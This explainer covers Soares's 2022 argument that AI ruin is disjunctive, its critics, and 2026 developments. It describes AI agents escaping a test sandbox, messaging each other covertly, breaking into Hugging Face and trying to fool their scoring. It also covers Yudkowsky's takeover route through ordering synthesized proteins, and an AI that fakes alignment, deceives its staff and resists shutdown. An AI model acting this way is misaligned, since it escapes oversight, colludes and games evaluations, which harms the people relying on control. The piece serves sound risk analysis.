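# The argument that AI ruin is disjunctive while survival is conjunctive

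## What did Nate Soares argue in 2022?

The disjunctive argument for AI ruin holds that humanity will survive the invention of very capable artificial intelligence only if many separate things go right, and that the failure of any one of them is enough for catastrophe. The best-known version is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) by Nate Soares, who posts as So8res. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%.

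In 2022, Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its most prominent researcher, helped found it in 2000. Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he joined. According to the introduction to Mounk's interview with him, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he is now MIRI's president and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Rutt, a podcast host who also interviewed him, lists Soares's subjects as including decision theory, value learning (how a machine might pick up human values) and the incentives that lead capable AIs to seek power.

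Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. Aligning an AGI means getting it to pursue what its developers intend, and to keep doing so once it is much more capable than it was in training. If developers fail, Soares expects ruin, meaning that a misaligned AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

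### One claim in two forms

A statement is conjunctive if it is true only when several things are all true, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough to make it true. For example, a traveller with three connecting flights arrives on time only if she catches the first, the second and the third. This is the same as saying that she is late if she misses the first, the second or the third.

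Soares's argument has the same form. If survival requires A, B and C, then by one of De Morgan's laws, ruin follows from not-A, not-B or not-C. So "survival is conjunctive" and "ruin is disjunctive" are the same claim, and any evidence for one supports the other equally. Someone who already accepts that survival has many requirements learns nothing new from hearing that there are many ways to fail.

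The form alone does put a bound on the probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, and a disjunction is never less probable. If one of the things survival needs has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, then survival has at most a one-in-ten chance, however well everything else goes and however the various things depend on one another. A single very hard requirement could therefore support a forecast of 90% ruin without the other items on the list.

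The entry gives Soares as its example of a disjunctive model of AI risk. Its conjunctive example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the catastrophe down into six conditions that must all hold for it to happen. Soares criticised Carlsmith's report that year in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Both kinds of model simplify, since a real disaster might happen either if two things go wrong together or if a third goes wrong on its own, which is neither purely conjunctive nor purely disjunctive.

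Calculating an actual probability rather than a bound takes more assumptions. The simplest is that the conditions are independent, meaning that success or failure on one doesn't change the chances of the others. One can then multiply the probabilities. Three conditions at 40% each give 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6% survival and 94% ruin. Starting from the 60% chance of each failure gives the same answer if one counts each world with multiple failures only once. Simply adding the three chances counts those worlds more than once and gives 180%, which can't be a probability.

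Soares's list has sixteen main items. If survival requires sixteen independent conditions, its probability is about 19% when each condition is 90% likely and about 85% when each is 99% likely. Sixteen nearly certain conditions therefore leave a much better chance of survival than three conditions at 40% each. The chance of survival depends on how likely each condition is as well as on how many there are.

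For sixteen equally likely, independent conditions to leave humanity a 10% chance, each would need a probability of just under 87%. A person could therefore think every item on the list quite likely to go well and still arrive at Soares's total. Soares himself assigned no probabilities to individual items, and he concedes in the same post that the conditions are correlated, so the 87% figure is only an illustration.

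### The post of 27 July 2022

Soares wrote to correct a misunderstanding. People kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would have to follow a narrow, difficult path to reach catastrophe, and they could not see why he was so confident that it would succeed. Soares wrote that most of the possible outcomes are ruin, and that the narrow path is the one that avoids it.

In a footnote, Soares addressed a second misreading. Several people had taken him to be saying that the chance of ruin is small but the stakes are so large that even a small chance deserves attention. He answered "No", because he thought ruin was the likely result.

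Soares puts the probability of ruin by misaligned AGI "in our lifetimes" at over 90%, but doesn't say what years that covers. The figure combines a guess about when AGI will arrive with a guess about what will happen then. Ruin by AGI within our lifetimes requires AGI to arrive within our lifetimes, so anyone who gives ruin more than 90% must give arrival more than 90% too. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who helped edit the post, later assessed the two guesses separately. He thought the case for extremely high risk was very strong, but the reasoning about timing was far less certain. Someone could accept everything Soares says about the difficulty of surviving AGI and still give a lower probability because they expect AGI later.

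Soares sorts the conditions into three groups. Four main conditions concern the state of the world, which must allow somebody to use AGI to make things good. Five concern technical alignment research, which must get far enough for well-meaning people to deploy AGI safely. The last seven concern the internal workings of the organisation that builds AGI. Soares calls each group non-exhaustive, so in his view meeting all sixteen would still not guarantee a good outcome.

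He also calls the whole argument a "toy model", meaning a rough sketch to convey the flavour of his thinking, and says his real views are subtler, take in more factors and are harder to put into words. One simplification he acknowledges is that the list assumes humanity will face an alignment problem under some time pressure. It might not if, for instance, researchers first learn to copy a human brain into software quickly and faithfully (whole-brain emulation), though that carries risks of its own. The chance of avoiding the problem in some such way sets a minimum for the chance of survival, however many alignment difficulties are on the list. Soares considered that minimum low enough to leave his overall estimate of the chance of ruin above 90%.

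Soares's estimate excludes deliberate misuse of AI. He says he could have added a list of such disasters, but that in a world that had cleared every hurdle on his list, the important players would have behaved fairly sensibly, and he expected the remaining dangers there to be moderate and tractable. This exclusion matters when comparing his number with other forecasts of AI catastrophe, many of which include terrorists and dictators as well as misaligned machines.

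### A premise missing from the list

The first substantial comment under the post came from a reader called titotal, who pointed out that Soares goes from "the AI is misaligned" to "everyone dies" without listing the premise that an early rogue AI would win. Titotal thought such a win quite unlikely, and argued that its probability belongs in the calculation whatever its value. A related objection was that AIs could do things nobody wants, making alignment a real problem, without causing extinction.

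Bensinger answered on 4 August with his reasons for expecting the AI to win. He argued that human brains are poorly suited to science, since evolution never selected them for it and the ability came as a side effect of other things. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. Engineers who set out to build a mind for mathematics and physics should be able to do far better, and he guessed that the hardware for it already existed. His main evidence was the board game Go. Only about a year after a program first beat a human professional, a professional beat the best program for the last time. AlphaGo Zero, a later system from DeepMind, surpassed what humans had learned in some 2,500 years of play after about 72 hours of practice against itself.

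Bensinger granted that Go proves nothing about work that depends on physical data, but called it a strong hint. It is a hint about how high ability can go. The reply does not address titotal's question, which was how much an AI with superhuman ability in science could do against people who control the power supply, the laboratories and the armies.

Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, published his own write-up at about the same time, and Soares links to it from the post. Lintz states the missing premise explicitly. He assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI means doom, because nobody will be able to stop it and it will not happen to arrive at values that lead it to spare us. Given that assumption, he reduces the requirements to three "pillars": technical alignment research, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the actors who might deploy.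 These correspond loosely to Soares's groups. Lintz warned that his version was only loosely connected to the original conversation and might differ considerably from what Soares meant.

Lintz imagines that victory takes 100 points, which humanity can collect from the three pillars in different proportions. It might score 33, 33 and 34, or it might score 90, 5 and 5 if somebody found a technical solution so cheap and easy to check that even careless companies would adopt it. Each pillar needs some minimum, since even an easy solution has to be put to use, but a great success on one can make up for weakness on the others.

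Lintz wrote short scenarios to show how the pillars matter. In one, DeepMind is close to finishing an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that Microsoft is about to deploy. DeepMind's chief executive reasons that its own system is the safer bet and releases it early, and it kills everyone. In another, the leading companies pool their efforts and build up a long lead, until the US government breaks up the coalition under antitrust law. In a happier scenario, researchers at MIRI stumble on a complete solution and send it to every laboratory in the world, and things turn out well despite fierce competition and poor leadership.

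This is a weaker claim than the title of Soares's post. Under a points system, humanity may be able to make up for a single failure elsewhere, whereas in a strict conjunction any failure is fatal. Lintz built the model around a qualification that Soares had already made. Soares wrote that some of his conditions trade off against one another, so that good enough technical work might remove the need for well-run teams or worldwide coordination, and he admitted that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive".

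The points system is compatible with pessimism as deep as MIRI's. Lintz reads MIRI's view as being that none of the pillars is terribly hard in principle, but all are very hard in practice, and that a more competent civilisation might well manage them. If humanity is heading for 10 points on each, being able to trade points between them doesn't help. Lintz said the framing made him understand why people at MIRI rated the odds of survival so low. He was less sure of the scoring, and wondered whether half a success on a pillar means anything.

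### A statement or a case?

Another complaint about the post is that Soares says what must happen but gives little reason to believe him. A commenter called RAB raised it in August 2022, writing that the post seemed to teach MIRI's view to people who did not know it, when it could have tried to persuade informed people who disagreed. RAB also named possibilities that the model leaves out, such as AGI being further off than MIRI supposed, or a frightening but survivable accident that prompts a huge effort to prevent the next one.

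The complaint came up again, more sharply, the next year in the discussion of *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023). Sempere, whose own estimate was around 10%, explained why estimates such as 80% doom by 2070 made him uneasy. He felt that the people around him treated Soares's reasoning as settling the matter. Bensinger replied that "debunked" was too strong a word for what Soares had done to the opposing view. He said that whether a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on the facts of the case, which was why Soares had argued for his conclusion rather than just asserting it.

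A critic replied that, on rereading, the July post had many statements of what Soares believes but few mechanisms, pathways or counter-considerations. The critic quoted his four conditions about the world and called them a good statement of what he thinks needs to happen, "but it is not a case for that". Readers can only check each condition against their intuition. One condition, for example, is that governments not get in the way of a group trying to save the world. Soares's evidence that they would is mostly the American government's handling of COVID-19. The critic expected the Department of Defense to be the branch that dealt with AGI, and thought it much more competent, capable for example of cutting off China's supply of chip-making equipment.

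This is a correct description of the post, which is a list. But Soares wrote it for people who had read the arguments elsewhere and still could not see why he called ruin disjunctive. Bensinger had told RAB that the intended readers already knew MIRI was pessimistic. Most of the arguments are in the companion posts.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity", in which he wrote that he did not expect humanity to solve alignment and proposed that people work to improve the very poor odds anyway. The date left some readers unsure how seriously to take it. In June he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to be lethal, and Soares said he mostly agreed with it. Soares then wrote several posts of his own. In June he described the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment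 does not. In July he explained why he thought most research plans missed the hard part of the problem, and why some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so that adding people does not speed it up. Three days before the post on disjunctive ruin, he listed things that might force a leading AI team to use up its head start.

Yudkowsky does argue for the premise that titotal found missing. He says that an AI with high enough cognitive powers and an ordinary channel to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. In his example, the AI gets on to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades somebody who has no idea that an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker, as the first step towards building its own molecular machinery.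 Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable system could do, and expects a real one to find something better.

A commenter on Sempere's essay complained that such stories skip the practical difficulties. The AI needs materials, a sophisticated enough laboratory, and designs that work with little testing, and people can meanwhile fight back or cut the electricity. The commenter added that if the ways for an AI to take over are disjunctive, so are the ways for the attempt to fail, and that one obstacle might block many plans at once. This is a fair reply to any single story, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's general claim that a much more capable mind would find a route its opponents had not thought of. That claim, however, needs support beyond the beaker story.

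Bensinger, who was also at MIRI, had been sending people to *AGI Ruin* when they asked why he was so worried, but he came to think it was too long and focused too much on specific open technical problems. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he instead gave ten points that were more basic, starting with the claim that AGI able to do science would outperform human intelligence immediately or very soon after its invention.

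The weighting he noticed also limits the answer to Sempere's side. There are pages of argument, good or bad, for the five conditions on alignment research, but much less for the political conditions. For those, Soares relied on a general judgement about how competently the world behaves, and little written that year would persuade a reader who trusts the Pentagon more than he does.

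## What would the wider world have to get right?

Soares's first four conditions concern the world around the organisation that builds AGI. Even if that organisation built an aligned AGI, a less careful developer could build a misaligned one soon afterwards. So there must be some way to use an early AGI to prevent this. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it, and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. Soares spends only a few lines on each condition, and most of the reasons for doubting them come from Yudkowsky's list of June 2022 and from a post about governments that Soares published that October.

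### A use for the first AGI

Soares limits the first condition to strategies that work with abilities developers could realistically align in an early system. In items 4 to 7 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that no modest, safe strategy would work.

He first claims that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them, so weaker and weaker organisations become able to build something lethal. He guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could do it too. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

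A developer therefore gains nothing by building a weak, safe system and stopping there. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Somebody has to carry out what MIRI calls a pivotal act, which means using the first AGI to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", with an AGI designing microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips. He offered this as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act takes, so that people could test alignment proposals against it, and he did not recommend doing it. A proposal that could not produce a system able to do something that large did not solve the problem.

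In item 7, Yudkowsky says that nobody has named a weak pivotal act, one that a harmless system could perform and that would still stop everybody else, because none exists. If people could stop their rivals by existing means, they would not need to wait for AI. They can't, because their rivals don't want to stop and are roughly as capable as they are. They therefore need a machine that can do what they could not work out how to do themselves, and that ability makes the machine dangerous. In Yudkowsky's view, they would also have to align it on the first critical try.

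The weakest step here is from "our rivals don't want to stop" to "only a superior machine could stop them". Governments routinely restrain unwilling people with laws, inspectors, export controls and treaties. If nobody has restrained AI developers so far, that may be because nobody with the power to do it has wanted to, and people can change their minds without an AGI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks the American government could, with essentially no further preparation, require American companies to slow down.

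Yudkowsky argued that AGI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which governments have contained fairly well. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain, and a bomb earns its owner no money. AGI would make its owners steadily richer until, at some point they couldn't identify in advance, it killed everyone, and better software would keep reducing the hardware required. He granted that governments might be able to control the supply of AI chips if few enough companies make them. His argument is a good reason to expect ordinary restraint to fail eventually. But restraint might only need to last until researchers had solved alignment, and an international halt that lasted that long would remove the need for a pivotal act. The first condition is therefore easier to meet than items 4 to 7 suggest, provided governments do much more than avoid interfering.

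### Knowing the strategy and accepting it

Soares gives no separate argument for doubting that a leading organisation would know and accept a workable strategy, but Yudkowsky's list contains the start of one. He wrote that every known pivotal act was too extreme for respectable discussion and that he expected this to continue. A company could hardly announce a plan to destroy its competitors' hardware, and even discussing one with its own staff would be awkward.

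By late 2026 at least one leading company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a strategy, though it contains no pivotal act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps for slowing down: outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly the access of employees, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation and explained what Anthropic calls the Race to the Top, in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

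Whether this satisfies Soares's condition depends on whether the strategy would work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that good practice will make AI safe without arguing for it, and that by racing to the front to set an example, Anthropic also encourages everyone else to race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

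The group had published a longer plan that summer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. They would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power over more companies and countries. So a candidate strategy exists and is well known. Amodei, however, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he believes that safe AI is possible. Soares's wording allows for this situation, in which a strategy is known but not accepted.

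Acceptance can change, though. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, but that events since the summer had convinced him it was now necessary. Soares's condition also assumes that a developer makes the decision, but a legislature could restrain developers by law even if they objected.

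### Enough time

The third condition requires the organisation to work out how to build AGI, work out how to build the kind it can align, then build and align it, and then use it. Its lead time, the time before somebody else can build a comparable system, determines how long it can take.

Suppose a company needs two years to align an AGI that it already knows how to build, and its nearest rival is six months behind. If the company takes its two years, the rival has eighteen months in which to deploy first. This is why Soares thought the condition very likely required either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that every organisation that can build it is cautious and friendly and deliberately avoids putting pressure on the others. Near the end of his list, he says this might mean having three years to solve alignment after reaching AGI rather than six months.

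The second situation is fragile because the least cautious developer sets the pace. If five companies could build AGI and each were 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five would hold back is only about 59%, assuming they decide independently. In reality they would watch one another, and each would find it easier to hold back if the others did than if they rushed.

In December 2026 the first situation does not hold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and also some months behind. A leading company therefore has to think about more than its competitors, because something close to its present system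 may be available within about a year to anyone with enough hardware, including people who have no interest in aligning it.

There are some signs of the second situation. Goertzel (2026) reported in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's September call to slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. Employees of the leading companies had also signed an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of development. Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several of the company's other founders signed it. Signing a letter is easy, so what the companies did is better evidence.

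### Anthropic's six weeks

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The decision was not prompted by an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

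Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It is substantial compared with a lead of a few months, but it is only about 4% of the three years in Soares's example.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, holding back the pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. He was more impressed by another measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into making models more capable. If the company did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, then in the project's model the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei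 wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two outcomes by about two months and three and a half to five months respectively, under the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

The figure of two or three days measures only how much later danger arrives. It leaves out what a hundred more people working on safety might achieve before then and how much harder the weights become to steal, which were the purposes Amodei gave. Roger Dearnaley made much the same point in a comment under StanislavKrym's post, and thought that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice for the company. Another commenter asked whether anyone could tell the delay from ordinary scheduling. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation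 of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training. Outsiders can't check this yet, which is one argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Anthropic had explained earlier in the year why one company's restraint achieves so little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of that name, repeats the company's statement that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that society needs. The delay may have set Anthropic back less than that suggests, because OpenAI also slowed down that year, after the break-in at Hugging Face. When two leaders slow down by similar amounts, neither loses its place to the other. This was Soares's second situation on a very small scale, as it lasted for weeks and did not include the Chinese developers.

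The main uncertainty in the third condition is how much time alignment needs. Soares's "several years" rests on his view of the technical research. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI do the safety research. The American companies' lead is shorter than even Amodei's estimate, the most optimistic of the three, so the third condition now fails unless the developers slow down together.

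### Would a warning shot move governments?

Soares's fourth condition is that no local or global power should "flail around" in a way that stops a group from saving the world with AGI. He complains that the US federal government responded to COVID-19 by banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment themselves.

As he wrote it, the condition only requires governments to do no harm. The other conditions require more. Amodei says that some of the agreements he wants between companies are legally difficult and will require government support, and governments would have to negotiate Lifland's international deal. Meeting the time condition through shared caution therefore requires their active help. Many people expected that help to come after a warning shot, an AI incident alarming enough to change policy but not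 fatal.

In October 2022 Soares argued that a warning shot would probably not change much. Early in 2021 he had been telling people in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on catastrophic risks, to put everything they could into making governments sensible about biological risk, as practice for AI. The obvious test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal to study them. A pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments often fund the laboratories, and Soares thought the only people pushing for the dangerous experiments were a handful of researchers who found them interesting. Even so, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Restricting AI would be far harder, because enormous commercial interests favour developing it and the case for expecting disaster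 is more abstract. Since the easier attempt had failed even after a real catastrophe, he saw little reason to expect the harder one to succeed.

He considered two objections. The first was that AI may need only small and imprecise interventions from governments, a view he admitted he did not really understand. The second was that governments may listen to senior advisers, and that the people worried about pandemics were still too young and obscure in 2020. He had some sympathy with the second, but said that anyone relying on it should explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

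Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, because governments are big, diverse and strange. He thought COVID-19, as a single example, left some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sanely about AGI, especially after warning shots. Another commenter listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least strongly, sometimes before any disaster. These included fixing computers that could not handle the year 2000 (Y2K), tracking asteroids, and paying to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union, which the United States did under the Nunn-Lugar programme. The same commenter thought Soares had started by expecting governments to be rational, found that they were not, and concluded too quickly that they were hopeless.

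The MIRI side replied that Soares had not used COVID-19 to show that governments always fail. In his view, AGI is a harder problem than anything governments have handled, including nuclear weapons and Y2K, so sensible people would have to help some government perform better than any government ever has. The pandemic was probably the last comparable chance to find out whether they could. A government that does worse than usual after a warning shot is very far from meeting that standard.

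This answer shifts the disagreement to how much governments would have to do. If they must carry out something like a rescue, Y2K is not reassuring. If they only have to limit the size of training runs at a few dozen companies for long enough, past successes are more relevant. But one participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, as with chemical weapons of little military use and refrigerant gases that had cheap substitutes, whereas many people want AGI. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, since many states would have liked to have them and few do, but in that case two superpowers both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller countries.

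Soares's central piece of evidence has weakened a little since then. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, note that by 2025 the American government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, although there had been hardly any global coordination. A response may therefore still come after five years. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that AI warning shots will be unclear, because an AI stupid enough to get caught would not look like a threat to the species, and companies could present any disaster as a reason to build better AI. They allow for one kind of exception. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an excuse to do it, though that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. People who wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way,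 if they were already in government and ready.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A fairly good test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes what she and other outside investigators found. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were looking for information about how their test was automatically scored, so that they could fool the scoring. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group.

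OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its announcement, quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Cotra thought it was a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last, because later agents might hide their activity better and companies might play down such problems. It was also a clearer warning than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not blame a malicious user, and it admitted that its models were responsible. However, Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

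The companies responded first. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward (Virtualization Review, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*). It added safeguards because of the breach and because early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI has since released Astra. At Anthropic, Amodei wanted to slow the whole industry, both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. A commenter on Soares's 2022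 post had mentioned a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The reaction inside the companies looks a good deal like the outcome that market described.

Governments have been slower. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Boone, Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and surrender the profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Xinhua reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. The civil penalty, $2,500 for each violation by each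 defendant, is at most a nuisance to a company of that size. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more.

Bonta is relying on existing California law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the state act against public nuisances. The state can use that law to punish a company for breaking its safety promises, but the law doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

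Limits of that kind would need new legislation, and Amodei's November outline proposes some. According to the passages Lifland quotes, besides the waiting period, it would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. It is still only an outline, though, and the three bills that Mowshowitz says Amodei supports are narrower and would all tighten control over advanced chips.

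The Trump administration has mostly resisted calls to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Yet Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that recommends outside evaluators across the industry. The hotline does not commit China to slowing down, but Bessent's claim that China would refuse is a guess until somebody makes a serious offer.

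Soares was wrong if he meant that a warning shot would have almost no effect. This one changed what the heads of the leading companies say in public, stopped some training for two weeks and put one company in court. But so far it has not led any government to do something difficult and well aimed about the central danger, which is what he said was missing. It also hasn't tested his worst case, in which a government wrecks a rescue, because nobody has attempted a rescue. And an incident without casualties is weak evidence of how governments would react to one that killed thousands.

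Five months is also very little time in politics. One participant in the 2022 discussion, who worked on influencing institutions, said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to pass a significant law and expect many failures on the way. By that standard, the response to Hugging Face has started respectably. But Cotra expected that within about six months, AI agents would probably be able to keep their own hidden operation running inside the company that built them.

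## What would alignment research have to get right?

A developer with a long lead and helpful governments would still need an AGI that it could trust to carry out a pivotal act or whatever else it planned. Soares's next five conditions concern the research needed to build such an AGI. People who see alignment as their job must have a central part in building and deploying AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work must be productive. Either the work can be divided among many people, or the researchers must have a great deal of time. They must also do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

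The claim that alignment researchers are central is easier to make now than it was in 2022. That year, Soares complained that most work on aligning AGI came from his own small community, a tiny fraction of the AI field. The leading companies now have alignment teams and build their chatbots partly with methods that alignment researchers invented. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano invented this method while he led alignment research at OpenAI.

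It is harder to show that such people decide what a company builds or releases. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In November 2026 he said that the laboratories should stop their work on better algorithms "right now" until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He was speaking as a private citizen, and even Anthropic, which has delayed a training run, has continued its research.

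### The first critical try

Alignment researchers would have to foresee every lethal problem, which is hard because engineers usually find a design's flaws by watching it fail. In item 3 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that they can't do this with an AI able to kill everyone. They can experiment on weaker systems as much as they like, but at some point somebody will run a dangerous system for the first time, and if its alignment fails then, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. He calls this the first critical try and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a hundred years which ideas work, and that with a textbook from a century ahead, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

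In items 10 to 14, he explains why success with weaker systems might not carry over. Developers train a system by running it, scoring what it does and adjusting it. They can't do that with behaviour that would kill them, so they must train the system where failure is harmless and hope that the result holds where it isn't. They also can't let the AI practise a dangerous task, such as destroying the world's GPUs, so both the ability to do it and the alignment have to come from safer tasks. Greater intelligence also lets an AI think of new options, which changes its situation even if its surroundings stay the same.

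Item 13 is about the order in which alignment problems appear as AI systems improve. One of these problems is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. With no other information, Yudkowsky guesses that it appears about halfway through the sequence. About half of the problems would then appear only after the AI had started faking its behaviour, when watching it was no longer a reliable way to find them. Researchers could try to bring out the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked in the dangerous system. Some problems may have no early form. An AI can't weigh a real opportunity to overthrow its makers until it has one, and Yudkowsky expects that training against a toy version would produce only fixes that fail later.

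### The sharp left turn

Soares described how alignment might break at an invented company called OpenMind. The company trains an AI in many video games and simulated environments to pursue an objective that its staff describe in English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for having little impact. It also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

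Then the AI starts generalising far beyond its training. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without having practised its most impressive feats. It still reasons as well as it was trained to, and if OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad outcomes were unlikely, that training holds too. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful.

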